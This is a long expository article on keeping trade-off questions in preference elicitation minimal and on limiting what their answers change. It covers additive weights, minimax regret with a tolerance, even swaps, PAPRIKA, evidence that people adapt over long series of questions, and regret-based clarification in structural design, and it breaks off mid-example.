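# Preference questions about a single trade-off: keeping them minimal and limiting what the answer changes

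## What a question about one trade-off is, and when it is minimal

A trade-off question asks a person whether a stated gain on one criterion is worth a stated loss on another, such as whether they would pay $40 more to arrive an hour sooner. Such questions come up wherever someone decides on another person's behalf. A travel agent or a piece of software may have several acceptable options, know everything relevant about each, and still not know which to choose, because the choice depends on how the client would weigh one benefit against another. Only the client can provide that information, and they may never have thought about it.

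Answering a question about a trade-off takes effort from the client, and the answer may later affect decisions the client did not have in mind. Designers have therefore tried to keep such questions small and, less often, to limit what an answer changes. These requirements come from separate literatures. The theory of weights comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, which governments and engineers use to compare options by several criteria. Computer scientists who study preference elicitation (finding out what people want by asking them) have contributed a test for when to stop asking. Researchers on voting have found ways to count questions and measure how demanding they are, and psychologists have measured how the way a question is asked shifts the answer.

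### Criteria, weights and additive value

A criterion is something people judge options by, such as cost or speed. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, tells analysts to take each option's performance on a criterion from objective evidence, or failing that from subject experts, and not from the people whose preferences are at issue. A plan's speed counts as a fact, so a trade-off question should cover only the preference, which is how much speed matters to the person answering.

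Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the amount someone must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. The simplest model that allows such compensation is additive. Each option has a score on each criterion, here between 0 and 1. Each criterion has a weight, which is how much it counts in the person's overall judgment, and the weights sum to 1. An option's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

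Additive models are usually used in practice, though they assume that the value of extra speed does not depend on the price. They also let a good score on one criterion make up for a terrible score on another. Where that is unacceptable, the Government Analysis Function's guide mentions a partial remedy, which is to set an absolute minimum for each criterion and remove the options that miss it before any weighing.

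It is easy to ask for weights badly, because a weight has meaning only together with a range of scores. The person is weighing the swing from the worst score to the best one. The British government's note *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, warns analysts never to derive weights from "relative importance alone", and gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is important, but its weight should be low if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, because it then hardly helps the family choose among them.

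People do not make this correction unprompted. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on three ways of asking for weights. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range of outcomes at all. When they compared swings or made trade-off judgments, their weights changed with the range, but by less than the theory requires.

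### Plans X and Y

Plan X scores 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on cheapness. Plan Y scores 0.5 on speed and 0.7 on cheapness. Write w for the weight on speed, which leaves 1 − w for cheapness. Then:

- X is worth 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- Y is worth 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.2w

Suppose the person's earlier answers place w between 0.4 and 1. The weights in that interval are the open preferences, meaning all the preferences the person could still have given those answers. Y is ahead by 0.62 to 0.48 at w = 0.4, and X is ahead by 0.9 to 0.5 at w = 1. The two are equal when 0.9w = 0.5, so w = 5/9, or about 0.56. This is the switch point, the weight at which the best option changes.

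Regret is the value lost by taking an option instead of the one that is best for the person's true preferences. We can't compute it while w is unknown, but we can easily find the worst-case regret, which is the largest regret an option could have under any of the preferences still open. Taking X loses at most 0.14, when w = 0.4, while taking Y loses up to 0.40, when w = 1. A cautious system that cannot ask should therefore take X. This makes X a sensible default action, which is what the system does if it does not ask or gets no answer.

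If someone answers "speed" to "Which matters more, speed or cheapness?", then w is above 0.5, since the weights sum to 1. If they answer "X" to "Would you take X or Y?", then w is above 5/9.

| Question and answer | Weights still open | Option to take | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0.4 to 1 | X | 0.14 |
| "Which matters more?" Cheapness | 0.4 to 0.5 | Y | 0 |
| "Which matters more?" Speed | 0.5 to 1 | X | 0.05 |
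| "X or Y?" Y | 0.4 to 5/9 | Y | 0 |
| "X or Y?" X | 5/9 to 1 | X | 0 |

The question about importance fails when the person's weight is between 0.5 and 5/9. Someone with such a weight will truthfully say that speed matters more, and will then get the plan that suits them less. Even the figure of 0.05 is generous, because it assumes that the person reads "speed" and "cheapness" as the full scales from 0 to 1. If they answer about importance in general, as the participants in the 1995 experiments seem to have done, their answer may not correspond to any particular value of w.

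We can repair the question without mentioning the plans by asking whether a rise in speed from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth a fall in cheapness from 0.7 to 0.2. The answer is yes when 0.4w > 0.5(1 − w), which means w > 5/9. Stating both changes makes the question equivalent to "X or Y?"

This is true of pairwise questions in additive models generally. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) shows that the answer depends only on the difference between the two options, here +0.4 on speed and −0.5 on cheapness, and that it yields one linear inequality on the weights. With two criteria, the possible weights form an interval, and the inequality cuts it at a point. With three, they form a triangle, and the inequality cuts it along a line. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes the adaptive version, in which the modeler uses earlier answers to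 design each new pair so that it shrinks the remaining set of possible weights as efficiently as possible.

The table assumes that answers contain no errors, but real answers do. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) allow for random error and prove that comparing two options directly is the most informative question if the aim is to sharpen the estimated difference between them. They call the result local because it doesn't establish which pair to ask about. In the example, random errors are fairly harmless because people are most likely to waver when w is close to 5/9, where the two plans are worth nearly the same. A misunderstanding, however, could lead to the full loss of 0.40.

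The switch point depends on the list of options as much as on the person. If we add a compromise plan that scores 0.7 on speed and 0.5 on cheapness, it is the best of the three for weights between 0.5 and 0.6. The answer to "X or Y?" then no longer determines which plan is best, although the remaining regret is only about 0.02.

### Tolerance

Whether a regret of 0.02 justifies another question depends on the tolerance, which is the largest regret the designer will accept without asking further. *RIGA* (2023), a method for searching large sets of options, keeps asking until some option's worst-case regret falls below the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the system continues until it has found the person's preferred option. *Consequence-guided clarification* (2026) applies a similar check, with a tolerance of 0.05, to incomplete engineering specifications.

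For X and Y alone the tolerance decides both whether to ask and what:

- At 0.14 or more, the system can take X and ask nothing.
- From 0.05 up to 0.14, it has to ask, and either question will do.
- Below 0.05, "Which matters more?" no longer suffices. The question has to cut close to 5/9, and "X or Y?" cuts exactly there.

A question that cuts at a weight c near the switch point leaves a worst-case regret of |0.9c − 0.5|. With a tolerance of 0.05, any cut between 0.50 and about 0.61 is good enough.

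The tolerance also determines which changes in the best option matter. The British note has an example with four options and four criteria, scored out of 100. Under the group's original weights, option A comes first with 85 points and option C second with 78.5. When the analysts raise the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60% and lower two others, C overtakes A, by 83 to 82.5. The note suggests that the group may then need to discuss which of the two to take forward. But if these two sets of weights and the mixtures between them are the only open preferences, keeping A could lose the group at most half a point, while choosing C could lose it up to 6.5. With a tolerance of one point, the group can therefore keep A without answering further questions.

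Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also observe that, in a near-tie, finding the exact winner can take many questions even though either choice would lose little value. They tested a stopping rule that allows up to a 10% chance of losing more than 5% of the value. In their simulations, the rule saved 11% to 36% of the additional comparisons the system could have asked for. In the runs it stopped, the loss exceeded 5% at most 9.5% of the time. The simulated users' errors followed an assumed distribution, so the results are stronger evidence for the rule's logic than for the size of the saving with real people.

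This mathematics does not determine how large the tolerance should be. A loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 is hard to judge until someone translates it into minutes and money. The person who sets the tolerance is usually not the one who bears the loss.

### Needed, small, or few

A "minimal" question can mean one that is needed, one that asks for little, or one of only a few questions in all.

The tolerance determines whether a question is needed. If some option is within tolerance for all preferences still open, no question is needed, however short and polite. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, assume that complete preference information is burdensome to collect and mostly unnecessary for an optimal decision. They test their approach on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes, about 60 billion possible configurations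 and 378 unknown numbers describing the customer's preferences. All but one of their questioning strategies reduced worst-case regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, on average over 20 simulated customers, so most of the 378 numbers never had to be determined precisely. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman had already proposed choosing each question by how far it lowers worst-case regret in *UCP-Networks* (2001). Worst-case regret suits designers who don't know how likely the various weights are. Designers who have probabilities can instead weigh the expected gain from an answer against the effort of giving it.

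The effort a single question requires is harder to pin down. "X or Y?" is plainly easier to answer than "What is your exact weight on speed?", and Braziunas and Boutilier likewise consider comparisons easier than questions that call for numerical calibration. Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026) try to quantify the difference in *Query-Based Committee Selection*. They study elections in which a voter sorts candidates into ranked groups, and one of their formulas multiplies the number of candidates by the number of groups, then subtracts a little if the groups are unequal in size. Choosing one of two candidates scores 4, picking a favorite out of four scores 7.5, and ranking all four scores 16. These scores follow from axioms about what ought to be harder, not from measurements of effort, so the ordering is open to dispute.

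Under one of these axioms, a question that yields no information must have zero cost, because the organizer could just as well leave it out. This is fine if the organizer does leave it out, but it is odd from the respondent's side. If the system asks someone to choose between X and Y when the tolerance is 0.2 and X would be good enough anyway, that person still spends effort answering.

Shah and Yu (2026) give a cleaner standard for the total number of questions in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*. They divide the number of questions a method asks by the smallest number that would have proved the result to someone who knew in advance whom to ask, and they call the worst value of this fraction the competitive ratio. Suppose the candidate with the most first choices wins an election. Asking all 100 voters for their favorite always works, but if 51 of them name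 the same candidate, those 51 answers would have been enough proof. The ratio is therefore about 2, and Shah and Yu prove that no method can guarantee a better one as the electorate grows. The ratio also applies to questions for a single person. With a tolerance of 0.03, a system that first asks "Which matters more?" and hears "speed" must then ask "X or Y?", so it asks two questions when one would have been enough.

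Here, a question is "minimal" if the system asks it only because no available option is within tolerance for all open preferences, and if it requests no more than is needed to find such an option. This definition doesn't limit the total amount the system asks over time, because reducing that total can require more demanding questions. For example, one demanding question that fixed w exactly would settle every later choice between speed and cheapness, while "X or Y?" settles only the current choice and the system may have to ask again later.

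### What an answer may change

A question can meet that definition even if its answer has large effects. Bounded influence is a stated limit on what an answer may change. The limit can apply to the options, the value at stake, or later decisions.

The simplest limit is on options. The answer to "X or Y?" may decide between X and Y, but a designer can prevent it from also removing a third plan from the list or changing a feature of X that the question didn't mention.

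The value at stake depends on the default action, which is what the system would do without an answer. If the default is X, the reply "X" changes nothing and the reply "Y" improves the outcome by at most 0.14. If the default is Y, the reply "X" can improve the outcome by up to 0.40, almost three times as much, even though the question and the possible replies are the same. To tell people how much depends on their answer, a system has to identify its default action first.

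Most of the difficulty comes from later decisions. The reach of an answer is the set of decisions, now and later, to which the system applies it. Suppose the person said "X", which puts w between 5/9 and 1 and leaves no regret in the first decision. The next day, the system must choose between two different plans: one scores 1 on speed and 0 on cheapness, the other 0.7 and 0.8. Their switch point is about 0.73, well inside the range still possible for w, so the earlier answer doesn't settle which plan is better. The safer choice now has a worst-case regret of 0.19, which is more than the 0.14 that prompted the original question.

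*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) states that a regret bound for one set of options does not usually carry over to another set, whereas a close estimate of the weights does. The less a question asks for beyond the decision at hand, the less its answer can support other decisions, and the stronger the case for limiting what the answer changes. A designer who wants an answer to govern many decisions has to ask for more, even if little is at stake in each one, because a loss of 0.14 is modest once but considerable if the system repeats it a hundred times.

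### What the question does to the person

These limits all concern how the answer influences the decision. The question may also influence the person, which regret calculations leave out because they treat w as existing before the question. Braziunas and Boutilier acknowledge this gap and leave the effects of framing and order to future experiments with human decision makers. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek point to older research on "decisional guidance", the ways a decision support system steers its users, deliberately or not.

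In the 1995 experiments, trade-off judgments put more weight on the most important attribute than importance ratings or swing weights did. Suppose this effect raises someone's weight on speed from 0.52 to 0.58, so that they say "X" where they would otherwise have said "Y". The difference in value is small, since X is worse than Y by 0.03 under the first weight and better by 0.02 under the second. It is less clear which weight is the true one. If the preference formed only as the person answered, "true preferences" in the definition of regret may not refer to a single number, and a system that chooses the wording has helped choose the plan.

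## Even swaps and PAPRIKA: comparing two criteria at a time

Even swaps and PAPRIKA are procedures that decision analysts have built from trade-off questions, in which people weigh two criteria at a time. Even swaps ends once one of the options being considered is found to be the best, whereas PAPRIKA continues until it can rank every option the criteria allow, including options nobody has proposed yet.

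### Alan Miller's office

Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa (1998) wrote *Even swaps* for decision makers whose criteria have no common measure, because one is in percentages and another in grades or colors. They offered a way to make such trades one at a time, but warned that the choices about value would still be hard. Hilton (2022) retells their running example in *Making Decisions*, a lecture for a software engineering course. Alan Miller, a computer scientist with a consulting practice, has an office lease that is about to expire and five offices to choose from. He starts by writing a consequences table, which lists how each option does on each criterion.

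| | Parkway | Lombard | Baranov | Montana | Pierpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute (minutes) | 45 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Customer access (%) | 50 | 80 | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| Office services | A | B | C | A | C |
| Size (square feet) | 800 | 700 | 500 | 950 | 700 |
| Monthly cost | $1,850 | $1,700 | $1,500 | $1,900 | $1,750 |

Alan can drop Pierpoint without consulting his preferences, because Lombard is the same size and better on everything else. An option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and no set of weights can reverse that. Parkway is almost as easy to drop, because Montana matches or beats it on everything except cost, where Parkway saves $50 a month. Dropping it takes a judgment, but Alan can't lose more than that $50 a month, however he weighs the criteria.

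That leaves Lombard, Baranov and Montana. An even swap changes one of these offices on paper. Alan moves it up or down on one criterion, and then decides what change on another criterion would exactly offset the move. He makes four swaps:

1. He lengthens Baranov's commute from 20 minutes to 25, and decides that a rise in customer access from 70% to 78% would make up for it.
2. He raises Baranov's services from C to B, which he thinks is worth $200 a month.
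3. He lowers Montana's services from A to B, and would want $100 a month off in return.
4. He enlarges Lombard from 700 to 950 square feet, which he thinks is worth $250 a month.

After the first three swaps, every office has a 25-minute commute and grade B services, so Alan can cross out both criteria.

| | Lombard | Baranov | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer access (%) | 80 | 78 | 85 |
| Size (square feet) | 700 | 500 | 950 |
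| Monthly cost | $1,700 | $1,700 | $1,800 |

Lombard now dominates Baranov. The fourth swap makes Lombard as large as Montana but raises its cost to $1,950, so Montana dominates Lombard and Alan should choose Montana. He never had to say how much commuting matters to him in general. He also didn't have to decide what would make up for Parkway's 45-minute commute, because Parkway was eliminated before the first swap.

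Even so, he made one swap too many. If he had left Montana's services alone and gone straight to floor space, Lombard would have come out at 950 square feet for $1,950. Montana would already have dominated it, with the same floor space for $1,900 and better services and access. Hilton repeats the advice to make the easier swaps first, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee the fewest swaps.

Even swaps also often require a more precise answer than the decision needs. In the shorter sequence, Alan would choose Montana whether he valued the extra 250 square feet at $250 a month or $900, because both exceed the $200 difference between the two offices. He could have reached the same decision by answering yes or no to "Is the extra space worth at least $200 a month?" The exact figure is still useful because it lets him make two offices equal on a criterion and then ignore that criterion.

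### Letting software choose the next swap

In the original method, people pick their own swaps. Bhattacharjya and Kephart, in *Bayesian Interactive Decision Support for Multi-Attribute Problems with Even Swaps*, describe a program that picks the swaps for them. It assumes an additive model and takes as given how the person values different levels of each criterion. The weights are unknown, so the program starts by assigning a probability to every possible set of weights. If it has no information about the person, it treats all sets as equally likely.

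For each pair of options, the program calculates the probability that the person would prefer one to the other. If that probability is high enough (90% in the experiments), it asks whether the person does prefer that option, and removes whichever one they reject. It asks for a swap only when no pair reaches the threshold. Bhattacharjya and Kephart justify this order on the grounds that comparisons are easy and swaps are demanding.

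To design a swap, the program takes the pair of options with the most probable winner and finds a criterion on which that option is behind. It then looks for a second criterion on which the option has enough of a lead to pay for catching up. Their example is a manager, Zoe, who is hiring. Two of her four candidates have dropped out, and the remaining two, Alice and Chris, have equal communication skills. On the other criteria they differ:

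| | Alice | Chris |
|---|---|---|
| Experience (years) | 6 | 2 |
| Technical skills (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 |
| References (1 to 5) | 5 | 4 |

Alice is behind Chris only on technical skills. Zoe could imagine raising that score to 4 and lowering either Alice's experience or the quality of her references. The program compares the chances that Alice would still be at least level with Chris after each change. We can calculate these chances by hand if we assume that all weights are equally likely, that value rises evenly along each scale, and that experience ranges from 1 to 6 years.

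The missing point of technical skill is a quarter of its scale, while Alice's lead in experience is four fifths of its scale. Her experience can therefore make up for the missing point unless technical skills weigh more than 3.2 times as much as experience. If all weights are equally likely, the chance that this ratio is 3.2 or less is 3.2/4.2, or about 76%. Her lead in references is only a quarter of its scale, so it can make up for the missing point only if references weigh at least as much as technical skills, and the chance of that is 50%. The better question is therefore about experience, which is the question Zoe answers in the example. She would give up one year of experience for the missing point, which leaves Alice with five years, and Alice then dominates Chris. Any answer up to four years would have led to the same hire.

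Zoe could not name a figure if she cared so much about technical skills that losing all of Alice's experience would not offset the extra point. Bhattacharjya and Kephart prove that when a swap has no answer, the reverse swap always works, so the program can offer that instead. Their proof assumes that people answer consistently, but they cite behavioral research suggesting that answers to a swap and to its reverse may disagree.

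They tested the program on simulated people, with 100 random decisions for each size of problem. They also ran it with learning switched off, so that earlier answers didn't affect the choice of later questions. With three criteria and eight options, learning reduced the average number of steps from 8.2 to 6.7. With five criteria and eight options, it reduced the average from 14.4 to 11.5. With only two options, the reduction was too small to matter. In the larger problems, learning also increased the share of the easier comparisons relative to swaps.

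The program asks fewer questions than these numbers suggest, because they include steps that the computer takes on its own, such as removing a dominated option. On the other hand, the tests used only simulated people, who always answered comparisons correctly. Bhattacharjya and Kephart say that experiments with human subjects would be a next step, and they consider the method practical for fewer than ten options. The program continues until a single option is left, even if the last two are worth almost the same to the person.

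### How PAPRIKA infers answers

Hansen and Ombler (2008), in *A new method for scoring additive multi‐attribute value models using pairwise rankings*, start from a different task, building a points system. This is an additive model in which each criterion has a few levels and each level earns a number of points. Their method, PAPRIKA ("Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives"), finds the points by asking people to choose between pairs of options.

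The options in these questions are hypothetical and differ on only two criteria. 1000minds' *What is the PAPRIKA method?*, a page from the company that Hansen and Ombler founded to sell the software, gives the example of a car with good fuel economy for $42,000 and a car with poor fuel economy for $30,000. The person picks one or says that they are equal, assuming the cars are otherwise the same. The company calls these the easiest possible questions about a trade-off. A trade-off needs at least two options and two criteria, but meeting that minimum doesn't determine how hard a question is to answer. In another example on the page, people choose between projects with "moderate" and "high" strategic alignment, and someone could puzzle over those words for longer than over the price of a car.

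PAPRIKA uses inference to reduce the number of questions. Suppose Alan wants a points system for offices with three criteria, each with a good and a bad level: low or high rent, large or small floor area, and short or long commute. There are eight possible offices and therefore 28 pairs. In 19 of these, one office dominates the other. The other nine require a judgment, but some of them repeat the same trade-off. For example, Alan can compare a cheap small office with an expensive large one when both are close to home or when both are far away. In an additive model, these are the same question because only the differences between the options count. That leaves six different comparisons.

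In the first question, Alan chooses a cheap small office over an expensive large one. In the second, he chooses a large office with a long commute over a small one with a short commute.

| Advantages compared | Result | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Low rent or large area | Low rent | Alan's first answer |
| Large area or short commute | Large area | Alan's second answer |
| Low rent or short commute | Low rent | Both answers together |
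| Low rent and short commute, or large area | Low rent and short commute | First answer |
| Low rent and large area, or short commute | Low rent and large area | Second answer |
| Large area and short commute, or low rent | Still open | Needs a third answer |

The third line follows by transitivity. If low rent counts for more than a large area, and a large area counts for more than a short commute, then low rent counts for more than a short commute. The next two lines follow because adding another advantage to the preferred side can't reverse the preference. Two answers are therefore enough to rank eight of the nine pairs that needed a judgment, and a third answer is enough to rank the last.

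The order of the questions can affect how many are needed. If the method had begun by comparing low rent with a short commute, Alan would have had to answer four questions instead of three. The best order depends on the answers, so nobody can know it in advance.

The savings grow with the size of the model. Eight criteria with four levels each allow 65,536 options and more than two billion pairs in which neither option dominates. Considering only two criteria at a time leaves 1,008 trade-offs, which a person can settle by answering about 95 questions. Five criteria with three levels each produce 90 such trade-offs and require about 25 questions. 1000minds also says that four criteria with three or four levels each require about 25 questions, and that most people answer them in under ten minutes.

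People can go on to questions about three or more criteria, but usually they don't need to. In simulations, stopping after the questions about two criteria produced a ranking of all possible options that correlated very highly with the person's true ranking. This is reassuring for a points system, but it is weaker evidence about any particular decision, because a correlation across thousands of options can be high even if the top two are in the wrong order. Part of the agreement also doesn't depend on how people weigh the criteria. In the example with eight offices, two people with very different priorities would agree on at least 19 of the 28 pairs, as long as both prefer low rent, more space and a shorter commute.

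A later version, PAPRIKA⁺⁺, chooses its questions more efficiently, reducing the average number of trade-offs by over 20% in some cases. Bhattacharjya and Kephart saved about the same proportion in their larger problems, but they counted steps and used only simulations. PAPRIKA⁺⁺ has also proved effective in surveys with real people.

### One decision or thousands

Both methods are designed to keep questions to a minimum, but even swaps does this for a single decision and PAPRIKA for repeated ones. If Alan only wants to rent an office this year, he needs three or four swaps. With PAPRIKA, he might answer about 25 questions on his five criteria, most of them about differences that don't exist between the available offices. If he had to make a similar choice every week, PAPRIKA would soon require fewer answers in total. At three swaps per decision, he would have made 27 swaps by the ninth week,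 and he would have had to state an amount for each one, whereas PAPRIKA only requires him to choose between two options.

The drawback of this economy is that each answer affects much more. Alan's statement that 250 square feet are worth $250 a month applies only to one change in one office. According to Hilton's lecture, the value of a change depends on the starting point, so the same extra space could be worth far more to someone in a cramped room. Alan can forget the figure once he has chosen his office. It has also affected only options he could see, so the method suits people who need to look at the options before they know what they prefer.

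This limit is only a convention of the method, and software can easily remove it. Bhattacharjya and Kephart's program turns every answer into a constraint on the person's weights. They use these constraints only to reach the current decision sooner, but a developer could also save them and apply them to the next decision. For people to rely on the limit, someone has to state it and build it into the software.

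PAPRIKA is meant to apply a person's answers to many alternatives beyond those in the questions. 1000minds suggests using the resulting points to rank thousands of patients or students as they come in. Its example points system for projects has five criteria with three to five levels each, which makes 900 possible kinds of project and more than 400,000 pairs. The example ranks 15 actual projects, but the same answers also rank the other kinds. The person who answered will never see most of these rankings, and a mistaken answer affects them just as a correct one does.

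A correct answer also may not apply in every case. Suppose Alan would use a large office only if it were nearby, because with a long commute he would mostly work from home. He might then prefer the large expensive office when both are nearby and the small cheap one when both are far away. PAPRIKA asks him once, "all else being equal", and applies his answer to both cases. Even swaps can handle this in theory, because Alan makes each judgment about a particular office with a known commute. Bhattacharjya and Kephart point out that this would be hard in practice, since he would have to keep all the other criteria in mind during every swap.

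The points can also imply more than the answers established. Suppose Alan says in his third answer that a large office with a short commute beats one whose only advantage is low rent. We could then give low rent, a large area and a short commute 4, 3 and 2 points, or 10, 9 and 8. Both systems agree with all his answers and rank the eight offices identically. But low rent is worth twice as much as a short commute in the first system and only a quarter more in the second, and Alan's answers don't favor either ratio. Someone who uses the scores to divide a budget, rather than only to rank options, may be relying on a preference that came from the software.

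### What happens over a long series of questions

PAPRIKA's questions all have the same form, and people may answer such questions differently as they go on. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and Wall (2022) argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that each answer provides information but also gives the person practice. With practice, people find shortcuts that suit the questionnaire but may not match how they decide elsewhere. Li and colleagues call this adaptation.

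In their first study, 300 people made 32 choices between a smaller amount of money soon and a larger amount later. Participants used the mouse to open boxes that hid the amounts and delays, so the researchers could see what people looked at. Participants opened an average of 8.9 boxes on the first question and 4.9 on the last. They also moved from considering each option as a whole toward comparing the options on a single feature.

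Which feature they compared depended partly on the layout. During the first half of the study, people who saw delays in hours increasingly compared delays, while people who saw the same delays in days mainly increased their comparisons of amounts. The people who saw hours were also less willing to wait, but their willingness did not change significantly as the questions went on. Li and colleagues think different people may have shifted in opposite directions. Consistent with this, people whose attention moved toward the amounts tended to become more patient.

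The other three studies tested whether preferences estimated from the first few answers predicted other behavior better than preferences estimated from all 20. Two measured how people value money over time, using a questionnaire that adapts to earlier answers. It estimates a discount factor, which describes how value declines with delay, and a present bias, which is an extra penalty for any delay, however short. In the last study, 70 people chose between laptops while a camera tracked their eyes.

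| Participants | What the answers had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,308 | Answers to a different questionnaire about money and time | Accuracy peaked at question 9 for the discount factor and 7 for present bias, then fell |
| The same 1,308 | Their own reports of behavior such as smoking and flossing | Accuracy leveled off from question 6 for the discount factor; no clear pattern for present bias |
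| 478, with credit scores for 417 | Credit scores | Accuracy leveled off from question 7 for the discount factor and 10 for present bias |
| 70 | A separate choice between six laptops | Accuracy peaked at question 6, or at question 3 if the separate choice came first |

The laptop study is the closest to a practical trade-off question. Each of its 20 questions offered four laptops that differed on six criteria, and participants had a small chance of receiving one they had chosen. They looked at 77% of the information in the first question and 61% in the last. When the separate choice came after these questions, estimates from the first six answers gave the laptop people picked an average probability of 69%. Including further answers made the predictions worse, and the narrowing of attention statistically explained part of the decline.

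Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract that more questions reduced accuracy in predicting both real-world behavior and related tasks. Their tests support this conclusion better for related tasks. Accuracy fell significantly only when the answers were used to predict another questionnaire or another laptop choice. For reported behavior and credit scores, accuracy stopped improving, so the later questions wasted people's time but did not measurably reduce accuracy.

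The declines may also have other causes. In the questionnaire about money and time, the questions get harder because they move toward options that the person finds almost equally attractive. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and they used a fixed set of questions in the laptop study to avoid it. But everyone in that study saw the questions in the same order, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a question's position from the effect of its content.

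None of the studies tested PAPRIKA or the even swaps method. People began to take shortcuts in the choices about money even though these involved only two criteria, an amount and a delay. PAPRIKA may therefore not avoid the problem in the laptop study, even though showing two criteria at a time leaves little to ignore. However, PAPRIKA keeps changing which two criteria it asks about, and this may help, since Li and colleagues suggest varying the format or adding breaks to slow adaptation. The evidence doesn't show whether later answers in a PAPRIKA survey are worse than earlier ones.

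Six or seven shouldn't be treated as a general limit, because a PAPRIKA survey that stopped there would leave most of its comparisons open, and losing that information could easily do more harm than the shortcuts do. A better response is to ask people to make a realistic choice outside the series, then check whether their later answers help to predict it. Checking for consistency isn't enough, because someone who always picks the cheaper option out of habit would pass the reliability test 1000minds recommends, which is to answer some questions again. In the first study by Li and colleagues, people's answers did not become less consistent as they adapted.

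For a single decision, questioning can stop once one option dominates the others, because another answer could not change the choice. This reason for asking few questions doesn't depend on these experiments. Zoe could stop after one swap question and Alan after four, fewer than in most of the series where accuracy peaked.

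## Structural design: asking only when no design is good enough under every reading

Alan could stop making swaps once one office dominated the others. A designer who accepts small losses can often stop sooner, as soon as some option is good enough whatever the missing answers are. The fullest test of this rule comes from mechanical engineering, where Shaoliang Yang and Jun Wang of Santa Clara University use it in *Consequence-guided clarification* to decide which gaps in a specification are worth asking about.

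The questions here are about missing specifications, not tastes. They come from topology optimization, in which software decides where to put a limited amount of material to make a structure as stiff as possible. The software needs the positions of the load and supports, and the space the structure may fill. Published problems often leave some of this vague. An arrow may show only roughly where a force acts, or a symbol may mark a support without showing its width. Whoever wrote the problem can fill the gap without weighing one benefit against another, so these are not trade-off questions. But the decision whether to ask has the same form, with possible specifications in place of possible weights. It is also easier to study, because the writer probably had a particular specification in mind before anyone asked.

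### Where the rule comes from

Yang and Wang say their way of choosing questions is closest to regret-based preference elicitation. *UCP-Networks* describes an early version for unknown weights. When no option is within tolerance, the system asks the question that would reduce worst-case regret the most if the person gave the least helpful answer. It stops if no question would improve the decision enough to justify the burden of answering it.

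Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, applied the idea to generalized additive utilities. These models add up scores for small groups of features. The groups may overlap, so the models can represent a home buyer who cares less about a large yard if there is a park nearby. In one of their examples, five configurations are possible, with worst-case regrets of 10, 7, 18, 15 and 15. The system should recommend the second, and it needs to ask a question only if a regret of 7 is too high. Braziunas and Boutilier later found that questions about a few features at a time could remove most of the regret, although only strategies that also asked about complete outcomes eliminated it.

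Critics consider worst-case regret too cautious, because it gives an unlikely preference as much influence as a likely one. Oddly, adding an option that nobody ends up choosing can also change which of the others has the lowest worst-case regret. Boutilier and colleagues reply that it is hard to assign probabilities to what a stranger wants, and much easier to set upper and lower limits. They also mention procurement clients who wanted a guarantee that they were not missing out on large savings, not just a good result on average.

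### Accepting a design or asking a question

Yang and Wang measure a design by its compliance, which is how much the structure gives under its load, so lower is better. Their method has five steps:

1. Someone lists the plausible readings. A reading is one complete way of filling in all the missing details, and the open readings are those that agree with every answer so far.
2. For each reading t, the software optimizes a design from two starting points. The reference V(t) is the lowest compliance that any computed design reaches under that reading.
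3. The software tries every design d under every reading and calculates its loss, which is C(d, t)/V(t) − 1, where C(d, t) is the design's compliance. A design that breaks the rules of a reading, for example by using too much material, counts as infinitely bad.
4. If some design has a loss of at most 0.05 under every open reading, the software accepts it and asks nothing.
5. If no design passes, the software asks about one missing detail, removes the readings that disagree with the answer, and returns to step 4.

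The loss is a relative form of regret. A design with a loss of 0.05 is 5% worse than the best design the software has found for that reading. Making the loss relative prevents a reading with a heavy load, under which every design has high compliance, from dominating the comparison.

To choose the question in step 5, the software uses the following quantity for any set S of readings:

B(S) = the minimum over computed designs d of the maximum over readings t in S of loss(d, t)

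B is the worst-case loss that would remain if the software had to commit to one design for a whole set of readings. For each missing detail, the software calculates B for the readings that each possible answer would leave open, and takes the largest result as that detail's score. It asks about the detail with the lowest score, so that even the least helpful answer leaves as small a worst-case loss as possible.

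In one test problem, the source omits the height and width of the load, which leaves six possible readings. None of the first four designs passes under all six, and the best of them has a worst-case loss of 671%. Asking about the width might not reduce that loss, but asking about the height would reduce it to at most 0.06%, so the software asks about the height. After the answer, it finds a design that passes under every remaining reading, so it never asks about the width, which an engineer would have had to supply on a standard form.

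### Two springs

Yang and Wang use a small example to explain why the test compares designs, and not only the best result possible under each reading. A designer divides one unit of material between two springs, giving x to the first and 1 − x to the second. The stiffness of each spring is the cube of its share. The specification leaves out a number θ between 0 and 1, which determines the forces: θ² on the first spring and (1 − θ)² on the second. The compliance is then

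C = θ⁴/x³ + (1 − θ)⁴/(1 − x)³

The best choice is x = θ, which gives a compliance of θ + (1 − θ) = 1 for every θ. Comparing only the best results therefore doesn't show that θ matters. If the designer assumes that θ is 0.5 and divides the material equally, but θ is really 0.2, the compliance is 0.0016/0.125 + 0.4096/0.125, or about 3.29, which is 229% worse than the best possible.

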